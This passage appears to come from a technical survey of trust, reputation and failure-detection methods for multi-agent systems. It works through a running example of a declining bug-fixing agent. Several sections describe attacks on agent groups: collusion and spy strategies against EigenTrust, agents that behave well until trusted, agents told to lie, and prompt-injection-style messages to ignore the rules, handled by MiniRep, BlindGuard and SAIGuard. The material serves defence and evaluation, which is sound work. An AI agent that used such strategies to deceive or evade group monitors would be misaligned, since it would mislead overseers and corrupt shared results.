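Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated file-sharing networks with 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers, and malicious peers making up 0% to 70% of the total. The malicious peers served only fake files and connected themselves to the busiest parts of the network. When they made up 40% of peers and trusted only each other, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers' mistakes alone made 5% of downloads fake.

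Attacks worked better when malicious peers served some genuine files. In a network of 53 honest and 20 malicious peers, the malicious ones did the most damage when half the files they served were genuine, which made 28% of all downloads fake. In another strategy, spies served only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who served fakes. The spies had to provide about 400 genuine files for the group to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when each malicious peer mixed genuine and fake files. The spies succeeded because they served genuine files but gave dishonest ratings, and EigenTrust relies on that combination being rare.

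These results depend on the pre-trusted peers being honest. Kamvar and colleagues report that without any pre-trusted peers, colluding peers could raise their scores substantially. They also assumed in their simulations that the network calculated every score correctly. In practice, several peers would calculate each score and vote on the answer, and colluding peers could influence the vote if they made up more than 40% of the network.

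### Why a low EigenTrust score is a poor reason to remove an agent

The simulated peers used the scores to choose download sources. They usually picked a source with probability proportional to its score, but they kept a 10% chance of picking a peer with a score of zero so that newcomers could earn a score. Nobody had to decide whether a peer should leave, and the scores are much less suited to that decision.

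One reason is that normalisation treats a bad record like no record. A has had four good results and two bad ones from D. After two more failures, the net count would be zero, the same as for an agent that A has never used, and another 40 failures would not lower it. If no one else trusted D either, its overall score would also be zero. The group could not then remove every agent with a score of zero without removing newcomers along with the agents that always fail.

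Net counts also favour agents that have done more work. On the orchestrator's own record, D has 20 successes and six failures, for a net count of 14. An agent with ten successes in ten tasks would have only 10.

A fixed cut-off causes another problem when the group changes size, because the scores always add up to one. The average score is 0.333 in a group of three and 0.01 in a group of 100, so D's 0.039 is far below the first average but nearly four times the second. If the orchestrator removed any agent scoring below 0.03, it would keep D now but remove an average agent once the group grew to 100. Multiplying each score by the number of agents corrects for group size, but the scores still only compare agents with one another. If every net count in the group fell by half, no score would change, so EigenTrust can't show that the whole group has got worse.

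In *Deliberative Curation*, an agent's voting weight combines its Beta and EigenTrust scores, but its rank, which determines what it may do, depends only on its Beta score and number of interactions. The same division would suit the coding group, which could use EigenTrust to help decide whose opinion of D to weigh most heavily and a Beta score to estimate how likely D is to succeed.

### Trust that depends on the topic

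EigenTrust gives D a single score that covers every kind of task. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) filters trust by topic as it passes between agents. Seliuchenko, the sole author, works for robutler.ai, which is building such a system.

TrustFlow uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of 384 numbers so that texts on similar topics point in similar directions. An agent's reputation is also a list of this kind. Its direction shows what the agent is known for, and its length shows how much reputation the agent has. When one agent gives another a task, part of the first agent's reputation passes to the second. In the version that did best on the main test, only the part that points in the direction of the task's topic passes. If D, known for fixing bugs, asked C to design a database, C would gain very little. As in EigenTrust, the calculation repeats until the reputations settle,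 with 85% of the weight on what comes from other agents. The rest comes from a starting profile based on each agent's public content, and the operator can add outside signals such as web authority.

Seliuchenko tested this on an artificial group of 50 agents in eight fields, including medicine, law and coding. The data contained 70 interactions with readable text and 612 without. For the unreadable ones, TrustFlow estimated the topic from the two agents' profiles and reduced their weight to 0.3. Ten search queries each returned five agents, and the agent's main field matched the query in 39 of the 50 results (78%). In a test without the unreadable interactions, increasing the readable ones from 70 to 156 raised the share of matches from 68% to 78%.

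The benchmark then added four attacks:

- Two finance agents gave each other many tasks and sent many more to popular agents in other fields. The number of correct results stayed at 39.
- Two medical agents did the same within medicine, and the number fell to 37.
- A malicious agent sent tasks to a clean intermediary, which passed them on to a popular agent. The number stayed at 39.
- Five finance agents gave one another tasks in a closed loop, and the number rose to 40.

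These small changes are weak evidence that TrustFlow resists attacks. A result counted as correct if the agent belonged to the right field, whether or not it was honest or competent. A medical attacker that reached the top of a medical search would therefore count as a correct result, and the closed loop may have raised the figure for that reason. Some attacks were also poorly aimed. Reputation flows from the agent that gives a task to the one that receives it, so an attacker that sends tasks to popular agents raises their reputation and not its own. Two malicious agents ranked only 39th and 42nd out of 50 by total reputation despite sending out 148 tasks, which is a more useful result.

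TrustFlow would not have detected D's decline unless another agent flagged it. It counts each task one agent gives another as a sign of trust, without recording how the work turned out. It also never discounts old interactions, which Seliuchenko lists as a limitation. D would have kept its reputation as long as it kept receiving work. Optional flags for harmful or low-quality behaviour can lower an agent's reputation, and in one test they cut the reputations of two malicious agents by 60% to 66%. But the flags are themselves witness reports, and they help only if accurate and prompt.

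### One score for everyone, or one for each observer

EigenTrust and TrustFlow give every agent the same view of D, whereas in RAPS each agent forms its own. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, each agent keeps private evidence about every counterpart and does not combine feedback from others.

An agent that has just joined can use a global score immediately. A group of 100 agents also needs only 100 global scores, compared with 9,900 if every agent keeps one for every other. But a global score hides differences in how well an agent works with others. D might work well with A's code and badly with B's, perhaps because B's part of the program is harder to debug. A global score is also a more attractive target, since anyone who distorts it misleads the whole group.

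With personal scores, a mistake by one observer does less damage. Buchegger and Le Boudec point out that a device excluded by some neighbours can usually still work with others and show that it has improved. But each observer needs enough evidence of its own, or enough reports it is willing to accept, before it can react.

Kamvar and colleagues suggest that each peer combine the two by taking a weighted average of an agent's global score and the share of its own trust that the peer gives that agent. With equal weights, A's score for D would be 0.07, halfway between the global 0.039 and A's own 0.1. B's score for D would be 0.02, because B has never worked with D. This average lets an agent avoid another that has served it badly, even if everyone else is satisfied.

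The kind of score the group needs depends on the change it is considering. Cutting the link from D to A mainly affects A, so A's own score for D may be enough. RAPS decides whether to cut links separately for each agent. Its published setting is lenient, since an agent stops sending messages to another only when it estimates the other's success rate at 30% or less. Replacing D would affect every agent that uses its patches. If A found them unreliable and E did not, the orchestrator would have to find out why before treating A's low score as a reason to replace D.

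## Deciding when the evidence justifies a change

D's score is 0.587 with older results discounted and 0.75 without. The orchestrator still needs a rule for deciding whether to act on the score. The simplest would be a cut-off, where any agent whose score falls below a set value loses its role.

### Why a single cut-off causes repeated switching

Suppose the orchestrator moves an agent to minor tasks when its score falls below 0.8 and restores it when the score rises above 0.8. Suppose also that a sound agent fails one task in ten. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a sound agent with a long record averages about 0.83. One failure takes it from 0.83 to 0.76, and the next three successes bring it back above 0.8. The orchestrator would therefore keep demoting and restoring the agent although its ability never changed.

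*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a framework for agents that hand tasks to one another. It warns that a task can bounce between two barely qualified agents, and that one failure can set off a cascade of reassignments. The paper suggests waiting periods, smaller reputation updates and rising fees for frequent reassignment.

A second threshold reduces the switching. The orchestrator could demote an agent when its score falls below 0.6 and restore it only when the score rises above 0.8. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it to avoid turning the heating on and off every minute. The sound agent at 0.83 would now need four failures in a row to lose its role. The choice of threshold is still arbitrary, though. D's score of 0.587 is only 0.013 below 0.6, much less than its standard deviation of 0.14.

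A demoted agent also needs a way to earn its role back, because an agent with no tasks can't improve its score. *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2024) describes a scheme in which agents judge their own fitness for each kind of task. An agent that has failed at hard tasks stops attempting them, but it can try again once it does well enough on an easier task of the same kind.

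The orchestrator should wait before applying the lower line of 0.6 to new agents, because a single early failure can put a sound agent below it. Starting from a flat prior, an agent with one success and one failure scores 0.5. Applying the line after two tasks would demote 19% of sound newcomers, while waiting until they had completed ten would demote 1.3%. However, waiting would also let a hopeless newcomer keep its role for ten tasks.

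A waiting period after each change also helps prevent unnecessary changes, because the other agents need a few tasks to adjust to a new agent and their scores may dip in the meantime. The system should not wait if an agent is deleting files or leaking passwords. *Intelligent AI Delegation* bases the response on whether the damage is reversible: the system can automatically reassign a task that it can redo, but it should stop the agent or call a person when a failure is serious and permanent.

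Work on data centres provides some evidence that it helps to wait before making a change. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (Suresh, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) addresses how a large group of programs should decide which members have failed. Each program in Rapid has ten observers, and an observer raises an alert when more than 40% of its last ten attempts to reach the program fail. Rapid treats one or two alerts about a program as noise and waits if there are three to eight. At nine or ten, it proposes removing the program, but only once no other program has three to eight alerts. Waiting for the other programs lets Rapid remove a whole group of failed programs in one step.

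Suresh and colleagues compared Rapid with two alternatives, ZooKeeper and the widely used Memberlist. They ran 1,000 programs and made ten of them alternate between losing all incoming messages for 20 seconds and recovering for 20 seconds. Rapid removed the ten and stayed stable, while Memberlist kept changing its membership list and never removed all ten. ZooKeeper did not react. When ten programs crashed instead, Rapid took about ten seconds longer than Memberlist to respond, because it measures each link several times before raising an alert.

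The coding group could copy the rule but would gain less from it. Rapid's observers each test their own connection, so nine alerts are nearly nine separate pieces of evidence. If A, B and E all complain about D because its patches failed the same test from C, their three complaints are only one piece of evidence.

### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is used to find the point where an agent's results stopped resembling those of a sound agent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) applies the version for successes and failures to decide when language-model agents should discard stored memories.

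The orchestrator first has to say what it means by sound and failing. Suppose that a sound agent succeeds 90% of the time and a failing one 50%. A failure has a 50% chance if the agent is failing and a 10% chance if it is sound, so it is five times as likely from a failing agent. A success is only 0.5/0.9 times as likely. The test adds up the natural logarithms of these ratios:

- each failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609
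- each success subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588
- if the sum would fall below zero, it becomes zero

Without the last rule, a good past would hide a bad present. D's first 20 results would have taken the sum to −7.36, and its last six would have brought it back only to −2.10. With the rule, the sum was zero after task 20, provided that at least three successes in a row followed each of D's two early failures. It then moved as follows:

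| Task | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | fail | fail | succeed | fail | succeed | fail |
| Sum | 1.61 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 4.24 | 3.65 | 5.26 |

The orchestrator raises an alarm when the sum crosses a threshold it chose beforehand. A threshold of 4.6, about ln(100), means that the results since the sum was last zero must be about 100 times as likely from a failing agent as from a sound one. D's sum crosses this threshold at task 26.

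The line sets the balance between false removals and detection delay. If the orchestrator replaced an agent at every alarm, the two simple rules from the start and two versions of this test would perform as follows:

| Rule | Average tasks before replacing an agent at 50% | Average tasks before replacing an agent at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 2 | 10 |
| Three failures in a row | 14 | 1,100 |
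| Sum reaches 4.6 | 9 | 560 |
| Sum reaches 5.0 | 10 | 1,000 |

With a threshold of 5.0, the test removes sound agents about as rarely as the rule of three failures in a row, but it catches a failing agent four tasks sooner. It is faster because a success between two failures lowers its sum only a little, while the other rule resets its count to zero.

### False alarms in large groups

A sound agent has a probability of 0.0013 of doing as badly as D, failing four or more of six tasks. The chance that at least one agent has such a run in its next six tasks is 0.6% in a group of five sound agents and 72% in a group of 1,000. An orchestrator that replaced any agent after such a run would regularly remove sound agents from the larger group.

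The test's false-alarm rate is higher than these figures suggest. The orchestrator checks the sum after every task, so a run of failures can start at any task, and three in a row are enough to cross 4.6. As a result, a sound agent sets off a false alarm every 560 tasks on average. If every agent does one task per round, a group of five gets a false alarm about every 112 rounds, and a group of 100 gets one about every six rounds.

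A large group can use a higher line. Raising it by 2.3 makes false alarms roughly ten times rarer and adds four or five tasks to the delay in detecting an agent that has fallen to 50%. The failing agent's sum still climbs by about half a point per task, while a sound agent needs a much less likely run of bad luck to reach the higher line.

An alarm is also less likely to be genuine when real declines are rare. D's sum of 5.26 means that a failing agent would be 193 times as likely as a sound one to produce D's last six results. The chance that D is failing is then about 91% if one agent in 20 is failing at any given time, but about 66% if only one in 100 is. The orchestrator can estimate this rate from earlier alarms, as long as someone investigated them and recorded which were genuine.

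These figures assume that a sound agent's failures are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each of a language model's outputs may depend on earlier ones, and that a monitor should allow for this. For example, one misleading note in D's working memory could cause three failures, which would stop once the note was gone. If failures come in clusters, false alarms will be more common than the table suggests, so the orchestrator should set the threshold using real records from agents it knows to be sound.

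### Declines that the test misses

The test is slow to detect small declines. With these settings, the sum tends to rise only if the success rate is below about 73%. An agent that slips from 90% to 80% takes about 67 tasks on average to set off the alarm, compared with nine for one that falls to 50%. If small declines matter, an orchestrator could run a second sum that compares 90% with 80%, though any test needs many results to tell those rates apart.

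A decline may also begin before the orchestrator has a normal period to compare with. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models lost accuracy within their first 20 turns as the conversation built up, although the tasks got no harder. None of the detection methods in the study passed its tests. Some measures of reply quality rose as accuracy fell, because the failing models' replies became more alike and still read coherently. The orchestrator should therefore run its test on checked results, such as whether the patch works, rather than on how good D's explanations look.

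Checked results come only at the end of a task, which is late if the task takes hours. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies cumulative-sum alarms to signals that arrive during a task. The method learns what is normal from successful runs alone, so it needs no examples of failure. Such an alarm could prompt the orchestrator to check D's current task, but the misleading quality measures are a reason not to replace D because of an alarm alone.

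The orchestrator may not know what success rates to assume for a sound or a failing agent. In *Trust assessment in the context of unrepresentative information*, Player (2019) presents a method developed with Nathan Griffiths that instead compares an agent's recent results with its older ones. The method tries every way of splitting a window of past results into an earlier and a later part, and deletes the earlier part if a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows that the two differ. Player argues that forgetting factors and fixed windows handle sudden changes badly, require knowing the rate of change in advance, and apply the same rate to every agent. This method discards old results only when it detects a change, so a steady agent keeps its long record.

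The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would probably not find a change in D. The success rate was 90% up to task 20 and 33% afterwards, a gap of 0.57. By the usual formula, the gap would have to be 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level with records of 20 and six tasks. The cumulative-sum test is more sensitive here because the two success rates it compares are set in advance. A test designed for yes-or-no results would also do better, since the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is conservative with such data.

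To get more data, Player pools results from agents with similar visible features. In the simulations, this method worked best when agents' behaviour changed. When behaviour stayed the same, the best method was one that checks whether past results are representative of the agent. The coding group could pool agents that run on the same model, but this would hide a problem that affected only D.

### When replacing the agent would not help

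An alarm shows only that D's results have changed, and harder bugs could be the cause. The orchestrator can allow for this by changing the rates in the test. Suppose a sound agent succeeds on only 60% of hard bugs and a failing one on 30%. Each failure then adds 0.56 and each success subtracts 0.69. If all of D's last six bugs were hard, the sum would end at 0.85, far below the line. D's four failures would then be almost no evidence against it, although they would be strong evidence if the bugs were ordinary.

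This correction depends on knowing which bugs are hard, and the orchestrator shouldn't judge that by whether D failed. It could give one of the failed bugs to another agent, or give D an old bug of a kind it used to fix, without D's earlier notes. If another agent fixes the failed bug easily and D now fails the old one, D is the likely cause. If the other agent also fails, the bug or the test is a more likely cause.

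*MetaCogAgent* (2026) makes a similar distinction when assigning each task. An agent that is not confident enough about a task requests the others' confidence levels, and the most confident agent takes it. If all of them fall below the cut-off, the system treats the problem as the whole group's: every agent tries the task separately, and a confidence-weighted vote picks the answer. The weakness is that agents estimate their own chances of success, so one that is confidently wrong never requests help.

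A shared fault usually shows up in several agents' records at once. Agents that run on the same model may all get worse after an update, and a broken test server makes every agent's work fail. Player gives the example of agents in one place losing power or communication together while agents elsewhere keep working. *Intelligent AI Delegation* lists an outage in an outside service, an inaccessible dataset and a change to the task as reasons to revise a plan, separately from any decline in an agent's performance.

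A sound agent has about a 1% chance of a false alarm in any six tasks. If false alarms are independent, the chance that two or more of five sound agents have one in the same six tasks is about one in a thousand. So if A, B and D all raise alarms this week, the orchestrator should look for a common cause before it replaces any of them. It should also compare results on the same kind of task. D is the only agent that fixes bugs, so good results from A and B on new features don't rule out a problem with the bugs or with C's tests.

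### Changing the structure because the work has changed

A new mix of tasks can justify reconfiguring even if no agent has got worse. In *Strategic Structural Reorganization in Multi-agent Systems Inspired by Social Organization Theory*, Mahani (2012) criticised earlier systems for reorganising only when performance fell below a threshold, messages took an inefficient route, or a set time had passed. Mahani thought these triggers missed some useful changes, and instead had the agents reorganise whenever the type of task changed.

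The main test was a simulated hunt in which groups of predators had to find and surround five prey on a grid. The predators could work as a coalition of equals who shared what they saw, or as a team with a leader. Under the new method, they searched as a coalition and switched to a team once they found prey. The score combined the proportion of prey caught with the speed of the hunt, and each figure comes from 75 runs.

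| Structure | 4 predators | 8 predators | 12 predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a coalition | 0.170 | 0.222 | 0.322 |
| Always a team | 0.102 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Switching | 0.117 | 0.251 | 0.365 |

With four predators, the fixed coalition did best by a wide margin, although it needed more messages. Switching did best in the larger groups. In a second test, teams of ten competed to herd cows on three maps. The switching agents beat the coalitions 50 to 8 overall but beat the fixed teams only 30 to 27. These results support picking a good structure for the task more clearly than they support switching between structures. The agents' abilities also never changed, so the experiments can't show how to respond to a decline like D's.

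In the coding group, this kind of change is often visible in advance. If the programmer stops asking for new features and wants only bug fixes before a release, the orchestrator can move A or B to bug fixing straight away, without waiting for D's score to fall under the load.

Another option is to review some links regularly, without waiting for an alarm. Kota and colleagues' agents picked links to review at random. Ahmadi and Allan, in *Efficient Self Adapting Agent Organizations* (2013), compared four better-informed ways of choosing:

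- The fixed approach reviews as many links as an agent's spare computing power allows.
- The need-based approach sets the number of reviews by how often past reviews led to a change.
- The performance-based approach reviews the neighbours that earned the smallest share of the value available from their tasks.
- The satisfaction-based approach reviews the neighbours that met the smallest share of the agent's requests.

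The first two approaches also start with the neighbours that have been least useful. All four consider promising outsiders as new partners. Ahmadi and Allan simulated each approach 100 times over 1,000 rounds and deducted the costs of communication and reorganisation from the profits. The satisfaction-based approach earned the most and the need-based approach the least, less even than Kota and colleagues' method. How often past reviews had led to changes was evidently a poor guide to how many the agents needed now. The best length of history was ten rounds, which did better than the latest round alone or the whole record.

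They also ran an experiment in which they disabled a fifth of the agents every 200 rounds and replaced them 15 rounds later. In another, they disabled no agents but changed the pattern of the tasks. Profits fell in both cases, then recovered as the agents revised their links, and the recovery was greater than when agents could not adapt. Rewiring can therefore help with a new mix of tasks as well as with lost members, as long as the group has the skills the new tasks need. Like Kota and colleagues' agents, these agents cooperated and had no reason to misreport their results.

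### Comparing the gain with the cost of switching

Even if D has declined, replacing it makes sense only if the group gains more than it loses. The orchestrator should make the change if

tasks left × (newcomer's chance of success − D's chance of success) > switching cost

Suppose 30 bug fixes remain and the orchestrator estimates the newcomer's chance of success at 0.70, between the 0.5 of a flat prior and the 0.85 typical of the group. Using D's discounted score of 0.587, the expected gain from replacing D is 30 × 0.113, or about 3.4 more successful tasks. If switching uses up the equivalent of two tasks, the change is worthwhile with 30 fixes left but not with fewer than 18. Using D's undiscounted score of 0.75, replacing it would lose an expected 1.5 tasks, so the decision depends on whether D's early results still count.

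Replacing D takes time while the newcomer reads the code, loses the knowledge in D's working memory, and can introduce mistakes during the handover. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured both the benefits and the losses of a handoff on an account-reconciliation task. A long working context makes an agent less accurate, so passing the work to an agent with a fresh context helps when the gain in accuracy outweighs the losses from the handoff. They measured the two effects separately and used the results to predict how often a system that divided the work would succeed. Their predictions were within 9 percentage points at every task length. If D's problem is a cluttered memory, restarting it with a short summary of its work may bring most of the benefit of replacing it, with less disruption.

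A change may also harm the work of other agents. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) enlarged the pool of agents available to systems and retested them on tasks they had already solved. The systems changed their choice of agents by 25% on tasks they now failed, compared with 13% on tasks they still solved. They failed mainly because they left out agents that the task needed, not because they gave work to irrelevant newcomers. After a change, the orchestrator should therefore rerun a few old tasks that involve the whole group, as well as checking the newcomer's own work.

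*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses a similar cost rule within a single task. A small model hands over to a larger one when the expected cost of carrying on exceeds that of handing over. In a coding test with two sizes of the same model, this did better than deciding after the small model had finished, at equal cost. The paper's main theoretical result is that the losses depend on how accurately the model estimates its own chance of success, and that the worst errors come from models that are confidently wrong. The orchestrator faces the same difficulty, since an error of 0.1 in either agent's estimated success rate changes the expected gain by three tasks.

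Replacing D also gains less on average if the problem might have an outside cause. Suppose the orchestrator sees a 50% chance that the problem lies with C's tests or the bugs themselves, in which case a newcomer would do no better than D. The expected gain falls from 3.4 tasks to 1.7, which is less than the two tasks lost by switching. If a check could identify the cause, the orchestrator would replace D only when D was at fault. Half the time it would gain 1.4 tasks after subtracting the two lost by switching, and otherwise it would leave D in place, for an average gain of 0.7. The check is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than 0.7 of a task's worth of work. Running one of C's tests against a patch known to be correct would take much less than that.

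The gain needed to justify a change also depends on how much failure the group can tolerate. Ahmadi (2014), in *Decision Making Using Trust and Risk in Self-Adaptive Agent Organization*, argues that an agent may reasonably accept a less reliable partner if it can tolerate a worse result or has few alternatives. The group might reasonably keep D for a while after a bug in a prototype, but perhaps not after one in a payment system.

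### Watching an agent more closely instead

When trust in D is low, the orchestrator has other options besides keeping D as before or removing it. Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), studied agents that could also offer payment by results, pay to monitor how a task was done, or point out how the outcome would affect the worker's reputation and so its future earnings. They wanted to help agents in groups that change too quickly for trust to build up, where cautious agents may refuse to work with anyone and so never gather evidence.

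Under their monitoring rule, the agent looks one step ahead, imagining one good and one bad result from the worker and recalculating what its next decision would be worth in each case. It monitors if the larger of the two changes in value exceeds the cost of monitoring. Monitoring is therefore most valuable when one more result could change the decision, and worth little for a worker with a long, steady record.

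Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 agents that assigned tasks to 500 workers of varying quality, in temporary groups that broke up after five rounds. An agent gained 12 points for each success, and lost one for each failure and two each time it monitored a worker. Agents that relied on trust alone gained 1.8 points per interaction on average. Those that could also monitor reached about 2.4 after 500 rounds, and those that could also use reputation as an incentive reached about 3.6. Agents that paid by results without monitoring gained almost nothing, because they never learned how much effort the workers were making. Agents monitored less as trust grew but never stopped, since new workers kept arriving.

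The largest improvement came from workers that wanted to protect their future earnings. That incentive could apply to a hired agent whose owner wants more business, but D is a session started by the programmer's own tool and earns nothing either way. Monitoring carries over better to D. The orchestrator could have E review every patch from D for the next few tasks and keep A from building on a patch until it passes, which limits the damage while more results come in.

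If C's tests turn out to be sound, the orchestrator would learn a good deal from five more monitored tasks. Five successes would lower D's sum from 5.26 to 2.32. They would also raise D's score from 0.587 to 0.71, slightly above the newcomer's 0.70, if the orchestrator did not discount the older results any further. Under the same assumption, three more failures and two successes would raise the sum to 8.91 and lower the score to 0.53. Switching would then have an expected gain of about 4.2 over the 25 remaining tasks, well above the switching cost of two.

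## Choosing the change and carrying it out

Suppose that C's tests turn out to be sound and D fails three of the five monitored tasks. D's score is now 0.53 and 25 bug fixes remain, so the orchestrator has good reason to change something. A milder change than replacing D is often worth trying first, because the orchestrator can easily reverse it if it has misjudged D.

| Change | What it fixes | What the group loses | How to undo it |
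|---|---|---|---|
| Lower an agent's weight | Wrong answers from one of several agents working on the same question | Some influence for an agent that may be right | Raise the weight at the next question |
| Send its work elsewhere | Weak results on some or all tasks | Other agents' time, and new evidence about the agent | Send it a task again |
| Cut its links | Errors that spread to other agents | Anything that only this agent knew | Restore the links and resend what the others missed |
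| Change its role | A poor match between agent and job | Experience in the old role | Change back, with a second handover |
| Replace it | A fault in the agent itself | Its working memory, and time for the handover | Restore a saved copy, if one exists |
| Regroup | Many unreliable agents, or a new kind of work | Working arrangements that several agents rely on | Repeat several handovers |

### Giving an agent less weight

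When several agents answer the same question, the group can keep an unreliable agent but give its answer less weight. *MiniRep* does this for groups that debate a question and then vote. Weighting votes by past results alone is risky, because three agents with good records could give the same wrong answer and outvote seven less trusted agents that are right. MiniRep therefore also judges each answer before the vote.

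It gives the answer a quality score, which combines its agreement with the other answers and a small language model's estimate that it is correct. A second model looks for signs of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore the rules or a false claim that everyone agrees. The agent's weight is then

weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalties

With no risk or penalties, an answer whose quality is 0.2 below the median gets 55% of the agent's past weight. If MiniRep blocks an answer as a suspected attack, the risk is at least 0.9 and the penalty is 0.01, so even an answer of median quality gets less than a hundred-thousandth of that weight, which effectively removes the agent from that vote. MiniRep also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model, so three with equal weights count for at most 1.11 times as much as one.

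The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious, and seven kinds of attack. For each figure, the table compares MiniRep with whichever of seven alternatives did best. The alternatives included simple majority voting, the Beta score and EigenTrust.

| Average score (%) | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Best alternative, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 66.75 | 59.25 | 61.95 | 54.37 |
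| Programming | 77.75 | 79.50 | 78.15 | 77.92 |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.75 | 21.50 | 21.16 | 19.59 |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 34.42 | 36.42 | 33.94 | 34.87 |

The only large gain was in mathematics, where MiniRep led by about 7.5 points whether or not there was an attack. This suggests the gain came mostly from judging answers better rather than resisting attackers. The alternatives didn't check the current answers before voting, so the comparison can't show how much MiniRep's long-term records contributed. The agents also never debated in these tests, because every method voted on the same stored answers.

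Some attackers behaved well until they had earned a good reputation, then began to submit wrong answers. In eight programming tests with these attackers, MiniRep beat every alternative by one to three points in five tests and tied for first in two.

Weighting would not help with D, because D is currently the only agent that fixes bugs. The orchestrator could have A attempt each bug as well and keep whichever patch passes the tests. If A succeeded on 80% of bugs and the two agents' failures were independent, at least one patch would work 91% of the time. But A would have to work on all 25 bugs, and agents that run on the same model may well fail on the same ones.

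### Sending work elsewhere

RAPS, in which each agent keeps its own scores for the others, changes where messages go. After finishing a step, an agent looks for others whose stated roles match what it has written, then drops those it considers unreliable.

Li and colleagues told some agents to lie on general-knowledge questions. Reputation made a large difference when three of the five agents lied, but a much smaller one when most were honest.

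| Liars among the five agents | Correct with reputation (%) | Correct without reputation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| 2 | 84.3 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 83.0 | 33.3 |

The test had only 153 questions, so the gap with no liars is two questions. The same language model working alone scored 81.7%, almost the same as the group with three liars. The watchdogs that judged the agents' work also ran on that model. A watchdog that could answer most of the questions itself could also recognise most of the lies, so the result may come more from the watchdogs' knowledge than from the scores.

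The records were probably short as well. RAPS's published procedure resets every score for each question and allows at most five rounds of messages. Starting from a flat prior, an agent stops sending work to another after two bad results in a row. Li and colleagues suggest carrying scores over between sessions as a future improvement. That would protect the group from known liars at the start of a question, but it would slow the response when an agent's work got worse. With their forgetting factor of 0.9, an agent with a long, flawless record could fail 11 times in a row before a colleague stopped using it. The liars in the test also made no reported attempt to manipulate the ratings, for example by answering honestly until they had earned trust.

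Rerouting is easy to undo in principle, but RAPS has no routine for undoing it. An agent updates its score for another only after sending it work, so once A stops using D, A's low score for D never changes. The file-sharing peers in the EigenTrust simulations avoided this problem by keeping a small chance of choosing a peer with a score of zero. The orchestrator could do the same by occasionally asking D to fix a minor bug and checking the patch before anyone uses it.

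Rerouting some of the 25 remaining bugs is attractive if another agent has time to spare. If A took ten and succeeded on 80% of them, while D kept the other 15 and succeeded on 53%, the group could expect about 16 successes. It could expect about 13 if D did them all, or about 15.5 if D were replaced, after deducting the two tasks lost to switching. These figures don't count the features that A would not write while fixing bugs.

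### Cutting an agent's links

Rerouting stops work from reaching an unreliable agent, but that agent may still send messages to others. Cutting its links stops its errors from spreading. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach against agents that an attacker has compromised through false instructions, false memories or malicious tools.

BlindGuard turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines this list with the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole group. Miao and colleagues trained it on replies from normal groups, adding random noise to some of them to imitate attacks, so it needs no examples of real attacks. Once trained, it compares each agent with all the others and cuts the links of those that differ most.

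This method detects unusual replies rather than poor long-run performance. It gives an agent no credit for a hundred good results, and it may mistake the only agent with the right answer for the attacker. It suits groups whose members all answer the same question, as in the tests, but in the coding group D's messages differ from C's because D fixes bugs and C writes tests.

When the agents' links were random, BlindGuard ranked a compromised agent as more suspicious than a sound one in 75% to 85% of comparisons, depending on the attack. But every test had exactly three compromised agents, and BlindGuard always flagged three, so the results don't show how often it would cut off sound agents if there were fewer attackers or none. With the same quota, it would isolate three of the five coding agents even if all five were sound. MiniRep has no quota and can block up to 30% of the agents as suspected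 attackers, but only those whose answers meet its tests for suspicion.

Cutting links can also deprive the group of information it needs. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this does the most harm when the suspect is central to the group. Their system leaves the agents connected and checks messages before delivery. It simulates how a message would affect the recipient and the rest of the group, and compares the result with normal behaviour. If the message looks dangerous, SAIGuard blocks it or has the sender rewrite it.

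Shi and colleagues compared BlindGuard and SAIGuard on groups of eight agents under four kinds of attack. Average accuracy was 63.8% with no defence, 76.1% with BlindGuard and 89.8% with SAIGuard. Cutting links, as BlindGuard does, was therefore better than doing nothing, even though it may have removed useful information. The comparison doesn't show how much was lost, because SAIGuard also detects attacks differently and acts earlier.

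The coding group can check messages more simply, by sending D's patches to A only after they pass the tests and E's review. A then still gets the fixes that work. Cutting the link makes sense if the tests miss many of D's errors, or if D's messages contain claims that nobody can check. If the orchestrator later restores the link, it must also send whatever A missed, or A will keep building on old code.

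### Changing an agent's role

D now has 22 successes in 31 tasks. Suppose the first 20 tasks were bugs in the program's user interface and the last 11 were bugs in its database. D's success rate is 90% on interface bugs and 36% on database bugs. The orchestrator could split the bug-fixing role, keeping D on interface bugs and giving database bugs to another agent. D would keep its experience, and the group would lose less than if it replaced D.

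Researchers studied this kind of division before language-model agents existed. *Dynamic Evolution of Role Taxonomies through Multidimensional Clustering in Multiagent Organizations* (Hermoso, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2009) describes a method for changing an organisation's structure using the trust that agents have built up in one another. It relies on clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups. In the coding group, clustering might show that some agents do well on database work and others on interfaces, even though all are called "programmer".

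A related system in *Role evolution in Open Multi-Agent Systems as an information source for trust* (2010) watches agents' interactions, develops a hierarchy of roles and assigns agents to roles based on their observed performance. Agents can then use these roles to choose partners, which helps in large, open groups where two agents seldom meet often enough to judge each other directly. For example, an agent that needs a database fix can look for a proven database specialist, even if it has never worked with one.

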